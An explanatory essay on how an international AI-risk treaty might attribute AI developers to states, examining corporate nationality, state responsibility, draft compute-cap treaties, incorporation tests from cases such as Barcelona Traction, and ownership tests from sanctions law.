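# Corporate nationality, control and researcher mobility in assigning AI risk to states

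## Why does a treaty on AI risk need to know which state a company belongs to?

Private companies build the most capable AI models, but treaties bind states. A treaty might give heavier duties to the states that contribute most to AI risk. It would then need a risk metric, a rule that turns facts about AI development into a score for each state, and the metric would have to specify which state each developer (the company or group of companies that trains a model) counts towards. The legal tie between a company and a state is called corporate nationality. Different bodies of law define it by where the company is registered, where it is managed, or who owns or controls it. Lawyers have argued over these tests for a century in disputes about investment, tax and wartime trade.

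Suppose a laboratory called Tern is registered in state P, where it has its research office. A company in state Q owns all of Tern's shares, appoints its directors and collects its profits. Tern trains its models in a rented data centre in state S. Its researchers grew up in a dozen countries and took their doctorates in four or five, and a few work from home in countries that have no other connection with the company. If a treaty scored states by the models their companies train, P, Q and S could each plausibly argue that Tern belongs to one of the others.

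### How a treaty reaches a private company

A treaty that limits the training of AI models would not normally bind Tern directly. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* observes that international law is still addressed mainly to states, even when it concerns business conduct. Each state that joins a treaty has to turn its promise into domestic law. After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, Congress passed an implementing act in 1998 and the Department of Commerce wrote regulations for American firms. Plans for limiting AI follow the same pattern. In the regime that *The Closing Window* (2026) describes, states ban training above a set amount of computation, implement the ban domestically, and submit to international verification so that rivals can trust one another.

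So a treaty's effect on Tern depends on jurisdiction, which is a state's legal power to make and enforce rules for a person, company or place. Territorial jurisdiction covers everyone and everything inside the state's borders, so S has it over the data centre and P has it over the research office. Jurisdiction by nationality covers the state's own citizens and companies wherever they act. If P's law treats Tern as a P company, P may also regulate what Tern does in S.

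The two kinds of jurisdiction overlap but are not equally strong. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without a rule that permits it, but left states much freer to pass laws about events abroad. P can forbid Tern to train a large model anywhere in the world and fine it at home for disobeying, but it cannot send officers into S to switch the machines off.

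Company groups complicate matters further. Tern is a subsidiary, a company that another company controls, and the company that controls it is its parent. Where parents themselves have parents, the one at the top that no other company controls is the ultimate parent. The law treats every company in such a chain as a separate legal person with its own debts and duties. Q therefore has undoubted jurisdiction over the parent, and can order it to use its votes on Tern's board, without Tern itself becoming a Q company. (A mere branch is different, since it is legally part of the company that opened it.)

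Models are also used outside the country where they were trained. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model. If the chatbot gives false health information, the local firm's liability is fairly clear, but the American company's is unsettled.

### When a state answers for a company

International law does not hold a state answerable for everything its companies do. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of jurists that codifies international law, adopted the governing articles in August 2001, and the Centre for International Law reproduces them in *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The articles are not a treaty, but lawyers generally regard them as customary law, the unwritten law that binds all states. Under Article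 2, a state commits a wrongful act only if an act or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations.

Article 4 attributes the conduct of a state's organs to the state. These organs are ministries, courts, the army and any other body that has this status in domestic law. If a defence ministry's own laboratory trained a model, the training would count as the state's conduct. Article 5 does the same for other bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, but only while they act in that capacity. If P authorised Tern to inspect rival laboratories on the government's behalf, P would answer for the inspections but not for Tern's own training runs.

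Article 8 concerns private persons and groups who act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control, "in carrying out the conduct". Those last words make the test hard to meet. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but declined to attribute their violations of the laws of war to it because the court lacked proof that it had effective control of the operations in question. A government that subsidises a developer, or buys most of what it makes, falls far short of effective control.

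Even state ownership does not by itself make a company's conduct an act of the state. *State responsibility for acts of SOEs* (Bekker, 2023) quotes a definition from the UN trade body UNCTAD that counts a commercial entity as state-owned when the government has a controlling interest, which can be as little as a significant minority stake. Under the Commission's commentary on Article 8, a state-owned company is still a separate legal person, and its conduct is not the state's unless the company exercises governmental authority or the state uses its ownership to direct that conduct. If the government of Q held every share in Tern's parent, Tern's next training run would not be an act of Q for that reason alone.

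### Due diligence

A state can nevertheless be at fault for its own inaction. Due diligence is the duty to take reasonable steps to stop private parties within a state's jurisdiction from causing serious harm abroad. Discussions of this duty usually start with the *Trail Smelter* arbitration between the United States and Canada. Sulphur dioxide from a private company's smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, drifted over the border and damaged crops and timber in Washington State. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or allow it to be used, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, where the harm is serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. It set operating limits for the smelter and made Canada responsible for ensuring that the smelter kept to them. The company's ownership did not affect the outcome, since the smelter stood in Canada and Canada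 could regulate it.

The tribunal spoke loosely of Canada's responsibility for the smelter's conduct. Later judgments distinguish more carefully between private conduct and the state's own failure. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice did not treat the initial attack as Iran's act, but it found Iran in breach for failing to protect the embassy. Once Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation, it became Iran's act as well, a rule the Commission later wrote into Article 11. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a factory on a shared river, the Court added that diligence requires a state both to adopt suitable rules and to enforce them with some vigilance against public and private operators.

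The Court's fullest recent treatment of this question is its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025. Some governments had argued that the emissions of private firms are not attributable to states. The Court replied that it did not need to attribute them, because states have a duty to regulate private actors and are responsible for their own failure to do so. For example, a state may be responsible if it has not passed the laws needed to limit the emissions of private actors "under its jurisdiction". Elsewhere the Court described a duty to prevent harm from activities within a state's "jurisdiction or control".

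The Court also distinguished two meanings of "attribution". Climate scientists use the word for estimating how much each of several causes contributed to an event, while lawyers use it for attaching an act or omission to a state. The Court thought scientific attribution feasible for climate change, since one can determine each state's total contribution to global emissions, past and present. But it insisted that the wrongful act is the breach of duty, not the emission itself. A risk metric is attribution in the scientific sense. A high score would mean that much AI risk arises in connection with a state, whether or not that state had done anything wrong. P's score can therefore include risk for which P is not legally responsible.

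It is uncertain how far this applies to AI. Advisory opinions are not binding, and this one concerned greenhouse gases, for which states already file inventories. A commentary from the University of Auckland notes that the Court gave little attention to private actors. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI that might threaten human survival. It bases this on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delay when the possible harm is grave and irreversible. The paper acknowledges that the exact legal content of the principle is disputed. If a court did accept a duty of diligence for AI, S would bear it for the data centre and P for the office. Q's position would be the one open to argument, because it depends on whether a state has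 "control" over what its companies' foreign subsidiaries do.

### How treaties word their reach

Drafters can settle some of these doubts in the treaty's text. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives each party three duties. It must prohibit people and companies on its territory, or in any other place under its jurisdiction, from doing what the convention forbids to states. It must not permit such activity in any place under its control, including territory it occupies or administers without owning. And it must extend its criminal law to forbidden acts that its nationals commit anywhere in the world, but only if those nationals are people, not companies.

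If an AI treaty used the same clause, that last restriction would mean that P did not have to punish Tern, as a company, for what it does in S. P would still have to police the office and be able to prosecute its own citizens on Tern's staff wherever they work. S would have to stop a forbidden training run in its data centre, whoever ordered it. Q would not have to do anything about Tern itself, but it would have to be able to prosecute any Q citizen who takes part.

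Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is shorter and vaguer. It requires each party to prohibit and prevent the forbidden activities within its territory, "under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere". A lawyer could read those words as covering a P company's laboratory in S, or as covering only places that P governs.

The published drafts of AI treaties resemble the older and vaguer model. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would bind the United States and China and be open to other states. It was drafted by a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that favours halting the development of superintelligence. Article IV bans training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps)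 and requires a report on any run above 10^22. Each party must apply the ban to itself and to "any entity within its jurisdiction". Article II defines twenty terms, but not "jurisdiction", so both P and S could have to report the same run by Tern.

MIRI's draft treaty avoids much of the difficulty of assigning companies to states by regulating hardware, because a chip has a physical location even when its user is abroad. Under Article V, each party must ensure that every cluster within its jurisdiction with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips is in a declared facility. It must also file a register of chips, with locations and serial numbers where available, at least every 90 days. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that the treaty focuses on hardware because software is much harder to monitor and AI chips pass through a few bottlenecks in manufacture.

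Two other drafts also start from territory. If Anyone Builds It's *Article I*, which accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, requires each party to prevent the development of superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions". This wording suggests that a state's jurisdiction extends beyond its borders, but doesn't specify how far. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a moratorium on dangerous AI development, both civilian and military. In the forum version, the definition of a whistleblower refers to the state "within whose borders" the dangerous work takes place.

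None of these bans needs a rule of corporate nationality, because they place the same prohibition on every party. It does no harm if two states are both bound to stop Tern, and it may help if one of them enforces the ban poorly. Scores do need such a rule. If P and S each count the whole of Tern, the national totals add up to more than the world total, and if each leaves Tern to the other, neither counts a large developer. How to divide a developer's score between states is a separate problem, but it arises as soon as duties vary with a number.

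Under a uniform ban, a company's nationality matters only when the state with the machines has not joined. If S stays outside the treaty, the parties can reach Tern only through P's power over its own companies, Q's power over the parent, or pressure on S. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, poses a similar problem for MIRI's drafters. They suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without being a party, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

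### Does any treaty score states by AI risk?

No treaty in force needs to know which state an AI company belongs to. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) identifies the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, as the only binding international treaty on AI. Under Article 16, parties are to manage the risks of AI systems in general, but the convention contains no duty aimed at general-purpose models, the broadly capable kind that Tern trains. It also does not rank its parties by the risk they generate, and MIRI's draft does not score them either. The draft treats the United States and China differently from later members by naming them to the first two seats on its Executive Council.

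A scoring treaty is not close either. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed only to continue a dialogue on AI and to discuss a mechanism for notifying each other of incidents (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). In November, a Kommersant headline said that five years of talks on AI safety had brought no progress (*Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса*, 2026). The article also reported the view of a project called AI100 that rules are possible only if the United States and China cooperate.

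The Montreal Protocol of 1987 on ozone-depleting chemicals already scores states by giving each party a "calculated level" of consumption. For each chemical, the party adds what it produces to what it imports, subtracts what it exports, and multiplies the result by a weight for the damage a kilogram does to the ozone layer. The sum over a group of chemicals is the party's level for that group, and the treaty limits that level. Developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per head of the main chemicals got ten more years to comply.

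That formula doesn't need corporate nationality, because a chemical plant and a customs post each stand in one country. Climate inventories also rely on territory, but they leave fuel burned in international shipping and aviation out of national totals because governments never agreed which country should count it. Tern is more like a ship than a chemical plant, because it is harder to place in one country.

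### Three things a metric might measure

Whether Tern should count towards P, Q or S depends on what the score is for. It could measure a state's power to regulate the developer, the profit the state draws from the developer, or the state's part in creating the developer's capability. There is a separate argument for each measure.

| What the score measures | Why a treaty might use it | Where it points for Tern |
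|---|---|---|
| Power to regulate | A state can perform only duties that its law and officials can carry out | S for the machines, P for the company and its office, Q through the parent |
| Profit | Those who gain from a risky activity should bear its costs | Mostly Q, with some tax and wages in P and rent in S |
| Contribution to capability | Those who helped to create a risk should help to reduce it | The states that trained the researchers or paid for their research, and S for computing |

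Power to regulate has the strongest basis in existing law, since due diligence depends on what a state could have done about activities within its jurisdiction or control. It also suits the duties that most drafts contain: licensing, inspecting, reporting and, if necessary, shutting down. A state that scores high on profit but has no authority over the data centre cannot carry out these duties. It can still pay, and profit would be a sensible basis for contributions to an international inspectorate or to the kind of pooled compensation fund that Tran considers for cross-border harms.

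Contribution to capability is the closest of the three to historical responsibility in climate law, and the hardest to determine. A country that educated half of Tern's researchers and then lost them to P helped to make the models possible, though it may have no power over Tern and earn nothing from it. Counting doctorates cannot settle whether that country should therefore carry heavier duties, because that is a question of fairness.

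A single score combining the three would hide such disagreements. Two states could have the same score for quite different reasons, and a duty that suited one could be useless for the other. A similar tension appears in the climate opinion, where the Court tied the duty of prevention to states' "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". This phrase from climate treaties covers both what a state has contributed to climate change and what it is able to do about it. A state that has contributed more may not be able to do more.

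The law already has tests for this, at least for deciding which state has the power to regulate a company. The simplest depends only on where the founders registered the company. Its best-known endorsement came from the International Court of Justice in the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970. Under that test, Tern belongs to P.

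## What follows if a company belongs to the state where it is incorporated?

The incorporation test assigns Tern to P. Its main advantage is that anyone can check the answer. Most countries keep a public register that shows when a company was formed and where it has its registered office, the official address for legal papers. Nobody has to trace the shareholders or judge who really makes the decisions. A company also normally has only one state of incorporation at a time, so a risk metric based on this test would not count any developer twice.

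### The Barcelona Traction case

The International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company, Limited* (1970) arose from the collapse of an electricity business. Barcelona Traction was a holding company formed in Toronto in 1911. By the start of the Spanish Civil War, it supplied most of Catalonia's electricity through Canadian and Spanish subsidiaries. Belgium said that most of the shares had come under Belgian ownership some years after the First World War. It put the Belgian holding at 88%, but Spain argued that no one had proved the shareholders were Belgian.

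Barcelona Traction had borrowed mainly in sterling, and it stopped paying interest when the Spanish Civil War began in 1936. Spain's exchange authorities later refused it the foreign currency it needed to resume payments. In February 1948 three Spaniards who had recently bought some of its bonds asked a court in Tarragona province to declare the company bankrupt, which it did within three days. An official dismissed the senior managers of two subsidiaries. Trustees then cancelled the subsidiaries' shares that were outside Spain, issued new ones, and in 1952 auctioned them to a newly formed Spanish company. Barcelona Traction still existed in Toronto, but it had lost everything it owned in Spain.

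Canada protested to Spain for several years and gave up in 1955. Belgium then sued on behalf of the shareholders. It was trying to exercise diplomatic protection, in which a state brings its own claim against another state for injuring one of its nationals. The Court ruled by fifteen votes to one that Belgium had no right to bring the claim, so it never decided whether Spain had acted unlawfully.

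The International Court of Justice (1970) reasoned from the separation between a company and its shareholders. Spain's measures had affected the company's rights. The shareholders lost money as a result, but a financial loss is not in itself a breach of a right. They would have had their own claim if Spain had interfered with their right to vote or to receive a declared dividend. Only the company's state could take up the company's claim. By long practice, that was the state under whose law the company was formed and where it had its registered office, in this case Canada. Canada's silence after 1955 did not transfer the right to claim to Belgium, because a state is free to decide whether to protect its nationals.

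The Court also worried that letting shareholders' states sue would create too many possible claimants. It saw no fair way to distinguish the owner of 1% of the shares from the owner of 90%, and shares in international companies are widely scattered and often change hands. The Court also thought it fair that people who set up a company abroad, usually for tax or other advantages, should bear the risk that the state they chose would not help them.

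The judgment supports the incorporation test less firmly than its reputation suggests. The Court noted that some states protect a company only if it is managed in their territory or if their nationals own a substantial part of it, and it made a point of listing Barcelona Traction's ties to Canada. The company had kept its accounts and share register there for decades, held board meetings there for many years and appeared in the records of the Canadian tax authorities. Judges Petrén and Onyeama pointed out in a joint declaration that Belgium and Spain had accepted that the company was Canadian. The Court therefore never had to rule on a company whose only tie to a state was its incorporation there.

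Some of the judges would have used other tests. According to the Court's summary, *Case Concerning the Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company, Limited (Second Phase)*, Judge Gros thought the right to claim belonged to the state whose national economy had suffered, but he found no proof that the company was part of Belgium's economy. His test is close to scoring states by profit.

### When registration is only a formality

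The International Law Commission dealt with the case that the Court had not reached. Article 9, in the Centre for International Law's *2006 Draft Articles on Diplomatic Protection* (2006), starts from the state of incorporation but moves the company's nationality to another state if all of these conditions hold:

- Nationals of another state or states control the company.
- The company has no substantial business activities in the state of incorporation.
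- The seat of management and the financial control of the company are both in one other state.

The International Law Commission said in its commentary that a state with only a weak link to a company will rarely be willing to protect it. But the Commission shared the Court's fear of competing claims, so it made the exception to the incorporation rule narrow. A company managed in one state and financially controlled from another keeps the nationality of the state where it is incorporated.

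Tern would not meet the second condition, because it has a research office in P. It would stay a P company even if every important decision came from Q. If Tern had only a postal address in P, and both its management and its financial control were in Q, it would become a Q company. S would have no claim to Tern in either case, because the location of a company's machines is irrelevant under Article 9.

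The real seat approach, which France and Germany have traditionally followed, makes the place of management the general rule rather than an exception. A company is subject to the law of the state where it has its central administration, wherever it is registered. This is meant to stop founders from avoiding a country's rules on capital, creditors or employees by registering the company abroad.

The real seat approach can produce harsh results. In the *Überseering* case, two Germans living in Düsseldorf had bought all the shares of a Dutch company. German courts concluded that the company's administration had moved to Germany. They held that it could not sue a builder over defective work, since it had never been formed under German law. In 2002 the European Court of Justice ruled that Germany had to recognise the company's capacity to sue, because companies formed in one member state are free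 to operate in another. This and similar rulings have greatly weakened the real seat approach within the European Union.

A company's seat can also be hard to find. A board can meet by video, and the people who approve a developer's budget may work on a different continent from those who decide what to train. If officials rely on the address in the company's documents, the test differs little from the incorporation test.

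### How investment tribunals use the test

Many investment treaties let a foreign company sue a government without waiting for its own state to take up the claim, but they still need a rule for deciding which companies are foreign. Many of the disputes go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body created by a 1965 convention. Article 25(2)(b) of the convention admits companies with the nationality of a member state other than the one they are suing. It also admits a local company if the parties have agreed to treat it as foreign because foreigners control it. Host governments often require foreign investors to work through a local company, and without this provision those investors would have no access to ICSID.

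The convention does not define a company's nationality, so the tribunal in ICSID's *Tokios Tokelės v. Ukraine* (April 2004) had to apply the definition in a treaty between Ukraine and Lithuania. Tokios Tokelės was a Lithuanian publisher with a subsidiary in Ukraine. Ukrainians owned 99% of its shares and made up two-thirds of its management. In 2002 it published a book that portrayed the Ukrainian opposition politician Yulia Tymoshenko favourably. The company alleged that the authorities retaliated against the subsidiary with tax investigations, lawsuits and document seizures. Ukraine objected that Ukrainians were in effect suing their own government, and asked the tribunal to determine the company's nationality by that of its owners.

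Two of the three arbitrators refused. The treaty protected "any entity established" in Lithuania under Lithuanian law, which included Tokios Tokelės. It mentioned control only to extend protection to companies from third countries, so the arbitrators inferred that its drafters had not wanted control to exclude a Lithuanian company. They likewise read the ICSID Convention's provision on foreign control as widening access. They accepted that a tribunal may disregard a company's separate identity in cases such as fraud or the evasion of legal obligations, but they found nothing of the kind, since the founders had set up the business in 1989, six years before the treaty came into force.

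The tribunal's president, Prosper Weil, disagreed in ICSID's *Dissenting Opinion*. He argued that two states cannot use a treaty between themselves to widen a jurisdiction that the ICSID Convention limits to international investment. He considered this investment domestic because Ukrainian money had gone into Ukraine by way of Lithuania. Weil did not accuse the owners of any abuse. He thought business law should respect whatever structure a company's owners choose, but that in matters between states "economic and political reality is to prevail over legal structure".

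Although Weil's argument better explains what the convention was for, the majority's is the better reading of the treaty. Drafters should note the majority's reading because it shows that arbitrators may take a treaty literally when it refers only to where a company is established, even if the result looks odd. States that want an exception for shell companies should write it into the text.

Many investment treaties contain such an exception, called a denial-of-benefits clause. It lets a state refuse protection to a company that is controlled by outsiders and has no substantial business where it is registered. The majority in *Tokios Tokelės* cited examples from the Energy Charter Treaty and from a treaty between Ukraine and the United States. Both apply to companies controlled by nationals of a third country. The treaty between the United States and Argentina also covers companies controlled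 by the denying state's own nationals, which was the situation in Ukraine's dispute. Even that wording might not have helped Ukraine, since the arbitrators thought the publisher's Lithuanian business was probably substantial.

Tribunals have also limited how far a company may reorganise itself to gain a treaty's protection. In 2011, after the Australian government announced its plan for plain cigarette packets, the Hong Kong company Philip Morris Asia became the owner of the Philip Morris group's Australian subsidiaries. Australia passed the law on 21 November 2011, and Philip Morris Asia began a claim the same day under the investment treaty between Hong Kong and Australia, according to IISD's *Corporate restructuring and abuse of rights*. The tribunal found that the main and perhaps only purpose of the change in ownership was to gain the treaty's protection against the new law, according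 to Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris Asia Limited -and- The Commonwealth of Australia* (2015). It rejected the claim as an abuse of rights.

Timing mattered to this result. The vLex digest of *Philip Morris Asia Ltd v Commonwealth of Australia* (2015) lists the foreseeability of the dispute among the main issues. Companies may generally choose a structure with treaty protection in mind, as the majority in *Tokios Tokelės* accepted, but not once a particular dispute is foreseeable. An AI treaty could similarly disregard any change of registration made after negotiations began. This would not affect a company that registered offshore twenty years earlier for other reasons.

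### Where the leading AI developers are incorporated

Several Chinese developers fit that description. The table below shows the company at the top of the corporate structure for each of eight leading developers, except DeepSeek. DeepSeek's founder holds it through Chinese partnerships, so the table shows its main operating company. The sources are annual reports for Alphabet, Alibaba and Tencent, Hong Kong prospectuses for MiniMax and Zhipu, and company registers for the rest.

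| Developer | Company | Place of incorporation | Main place of management |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Group PBC | Delaware, United States | San Francisco |
| Anthropic | Anthropic PBC | Delaware, United States | San Francisco |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet Inc. | Delaware, United States | Mountain View, California |
| Alibaba | Alibaba Group Holding Limited | Cayman Islands | Hangzhou |
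| Tencent | Tencent Holdings Limited | Cayman Islands | Shenzhen |
| MiniMax | MiniMax Group Inc. | Cayman Islands | Shanghai |
| Zhipu | Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited | China | Beijing |
| DeepSeek | Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Basic Technology Research Co., Ltd. | China | Hangzhou |

Five of the eight are incorporated and managed in the same country. The other three would count towards the Cayman Islands, as would ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Chinese technology companies have used Cayman parents since the 1990s, mainly to raise money from foreign investors and list their shares in New York or Hong Kong. The choice has little to do with AI. MiniMax and Zhipu are both Chinese start-ups that train large models, and both listed in Hong Kong in the same week of January 2026, but only Zhipu would add to China's score.

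The Cayman Islands are a British Overseas Territory, not a state, and the United Kingdom conducts their foreign relations. If the United Kingdom joined a scoring treaty and extended it to the territory, its score would include Alibaba, Tencent and MiniMax, which are incorporated there. If it joined without extending the treaty, as it often does, those developers might not count towards any state's score.

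The Cayman Islands has some power over the companies on its register. It could fine a parent company, demand information about its owners, remove it from the register or ask a court to wind it up. It could also pass a law forbidding Cayman companies to own businesses that train models above a certain size. But Alibaba's registered office there is at a firm that provides such addresses. The engineers, the managers and most of the data centres are elsewhere, and Cayman inspectors have no authority to enter a building in Hangzhou. In China, parts of the business may depend on contracts that give the parent control without shares, which makes an order from the parent even harder to enforce.

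In January 2024, a Hong Kong court ordered the winding-up of the parent of the Chinese property developer Evergrande, which was also a Cayman company. By August 2025, the liquidators had sold assets worth about $255 million, against creditors' claims of about $45 billion. Much of the shortfall may be due to Evergrande's insolvency, but the liquidators also had great difficulty reaching assets in mainland China. A Cayman order to stop a training run would face the same difficulty.

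A company can also move its registration easily. Tencent's parent was first registered in the British Virgin Islands and transferred its registration to the Cayman Islands in 2004 without closing down. Under the incorporation test, a similar transfer today would shift all of Tencent's score to another territory, even if no engineers or chips moved.

A metric could instead look at the subsidiary that does the training. Alibaba would then probably count towards China, and Google DeepMind might count towards the United Kingdom, where it has its own company. But a group can set up a new subsidiary in a few days and have it sign the contracts for the next model. The incorporation test gives a definite answer for each company, but it doesn't determine which company in a group the metric should use.

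Article 9 would correct some of these results. MiniMax's founder holds shares with extra votes, and its managers work in Shanghai, so the company would probably become Chinese. The result for Alibaba and Tencent is less certain. Neither has substantial operations in the Cayman Islands, and both are managed from China, but their shareholders are spread around the world. Tencent's largest shareholder is Prosus, an investment company based in the Netherlands. If "financial control" means the place where executives manage the money, it lies in China. If it means shareholders' power, it may not lie in any one state, in which case both companies would still belong to the Cayman Islands.

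### From the right to sue to the duty to regulate

Much of the Court's reasoning in *Barcelona Traction* does not carry over to a scoring treaty, because the case was about who may complain when a state injures a company, and the treaty would decide who has to act when a company might injure others. When Canada dropped the case, the people who suffered were shareholders of a company whose founders had chosen Canada. But if an offshore government fails to supervise a developer, the people harmed may live anywhere and will have had no part in choosing where the developer was registered.

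A company that wants protection also has a reason to register in a state that can provide it, while one that wants to avoid regulation will prefer a state that is weak or uninterested. Protection is optional for the state, whereas a treaty duty would not be. The Court feared that many governments would press claims for the same loss, but there is no real equivalent to that problem when several governments have to supervise the same developer.

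The Court did not intend its rule to help companies escape their obligations. It listed preventing "the evasion of legal requirements or of obligations" among the reasons national courts disregard a company's separate identity. A state could rely on this against a developer that moved offshore to avoid a treaty. It would be much harder to use against Alibaba, because its Cayman parent dates from 1999.

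The test would still leave the United States and China little to argue about, because nationality would depend on an entry in a register. A dispute over who really controls a company could go on for years and might require access to confidential contracts. The state of incorporation can also require disclosure of a company's owners, disqualify its directors and make registration conditional on a licence. For most of the developers in the table, the test gives a sensible answer with almost no effort. It would therefore work well as a starting point, provided the treaty made an exception for companies with no real business where they are registered.

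The law of the sea already has a rule of this kind for companies that take on duties. A company needs a state to sponsor it before it can explore or mine the deep seabed, and that state must take steps to make sure the company obeys the rules. The International Seabed Authority (2014) notes that applicants must also meet requirements of nationality or control. If a company has the nationality of one member state but another member state or its nationals effectively control it, Annex III of the Convention on the Law of the Sea requires both states to sponsor it. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea warned that weaker standards for some sponsors could encourage companies to seek "sponsoring States of convenience".

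Under a similar rule for AI, China could not avoid responsibility for MiniMax on the grounds that the company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands. But someone would first have to establish that Chinese nationals effectively control the company, and the incorporation test was meant to avoid that kind of inquiry.

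## How do ownership and control tests tie a company to a state?

Banks and exporters check who owns or controls companies every day, because sanctions law penalizes them for dealing with a company covered by sanctions. Since people on a sanctions list may trade through unlisted companies, the rules also cover companies that a listed person owns or, in some countries, controls. These rules link a company to a person rather than a state, so a risk metric that borrowed them would also need a rule for assigning the owner to a state. This is difficult because many people are citizens of one country and live in another.

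### Counting shares

The best-known ownership test is the 50 Percent Rule of the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that administers sanctions. OFAC keeps a list of "blocked" persons. Americans must freeze their property and may not do business with them. The rule also blocks any company in which one or more blocked persons together own at least 50%, directly or indirectly.

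OFAC counts shares that a blocked person owns "indirectly", through another company, only if blocked persons own at least 50% of that company. In OFAC's first example, a blocked person X owns 50% of company A, which owns 50% of company B. X's stake makes A a blocked company, so A's whole stake in B counts and B is blocked too. Yet if both companies paid out all their profits, X would receive only 50% × 50% = 25% of B's.

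The same reasoning gives these results:

| Who owns what | X's share of the last company's profits | Does the rule block the last company? |
|---|---|---|
| X owns 50% of A, and A owns 50% of B | 25% | Yes |
| X and another blocked person each own 25% of B | 25% | Yes |
| X owns 50% of A, A owns 50% of B, B owns 50% of C, and C owns 50% of D | 6.25% | Yes |
| X owns 49% of B | 49% | No |
| X owns 49% of A, and A owns all of B | 49% | No |

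These results make more sense if ownership is read as a rough measure of power rather than a claim to profits, since a sixteenth of the profits is enough in one case and almost half is too little in another. Half the shares normally carry half the votes, which is enough to veto anything that needs a majority, and a chain of such holdings extends the veto to companies further down. So a metric for profit should multiply the percentages, while a metric for the power to regulate would do better to assess ownership level by level, as OFAC does.

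OFAC can add different owners' shares together because the owners are all on the same list. A metric would have to add shares up by state, and the exact threshold would then matter. Suppose two Canadians and two Brazilians each own a quarter of a developer. A threshold of "50% or more" ties the developer to both countries, while "more than 50%" ties it to neither. With a lower threshold, more states could qualify at once, up to five at 20%.

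The US Commerce Department adopted the 50 Percent Rule for export controls in September 2025. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the Entity List, which names foreign companies and other bodies that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology. A listing used to cover a company's branches but not its subsidiaries, so a listed firm could set up a new company and keep buying. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), usually called the Affiliates Rule, extended the restrictions to any foreign company that listed entities own by 50% or more. In the rule's example, two listed companies own 35% and 15% of a third, which together meet the threshold. The third company then comes under the stricter of its owners' restrictions, even if the stricter ones apply to the owner with only 15%. Indirect holdings are assessed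 level by level, and the law firm Baker McKenzie warns exporters not to multiply the percentages across levels.

BIS made exporters responsible for finding out who owned their customers, and held them liable even for innocent mistakes. An exporter who knew that a listed company held shares in a customer, but not how many, had to find out, apply for a licence or find an exception that covered the sale. BIS did not adopt a control test, but it described a significant minority stake or shared directors as a warning sign that called for more checks. It also invited comments on whether the 50% threshold was too high.

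The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks. BIS suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China (Skadden, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025). The suspension followed a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in Busan, South Korea (Squire Patton Boggs, *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, 2025). BIS later extended the suspension until 10 January 2027 (BIS, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2026). Governments are likely to bargain over a scoring treaty's definition of ownership in the same way.

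### Control under European and British sanctions

European Union sanctions freeze assets that a listed person owns, holds or controls, so they cover a company that the person runs but owns little of, which the 50 Percent Rule does not. The EU Council's guidance treats holding half or more of the shares as ownership, and lists signs of control, any one of which is normally enough. They include the power to appoint or remove most of the board, a majority of the votes under an agreement with other shareholders, and a right to dominant influence under a contract or the company's own constitution. The company can try to rebut the conclusion with evidence.

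Britain's sanctions on Russia use two alternative conditions, set out in Regulation 7. A listed person meets the first by holding more than 50% of the shares or votes, or by having the right to appoint or remove most of the board. Exactly 50% is not enough, so B in OFAC's example would not meet this condition. The second, much broader condition covers any company if the listed person could reasonably be expected to be able, by whatever means, to get its affairs run as he or she wishes, at least in significant respects.

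English judges have disagreed about how far that second condition extends. PJSC National Bank Trust, a Russian bank suing the businessman Boris Mints in London, belonged almost entirely to Russia's central bank. Britain had put both the central bank's governor and President Putin on its sanctions list. In *Mints v PJSC National Bank Trust & Anr* (2023), the Court of Appeal considered whether a listed person controls a body that is not a personal asset but that he or she can influence through political office. The trial judge had thought not, but the appeal judges thought the condition covered any entity in which a listed person "calls the shots", as Greenberg Traurig's *UK Court of Appeal Expands Scope of Control Under Russia Sanctions Regulations* (2023) reports. According to WilmerHale's *Court Judgment Regarding Scope of the Ownership and Control Test* (2023), they accepted that on this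 reading Putin "could be deemed to control everything in Russia". These remarks did not bind later courts, because the judges did not need them to decide the appeal.

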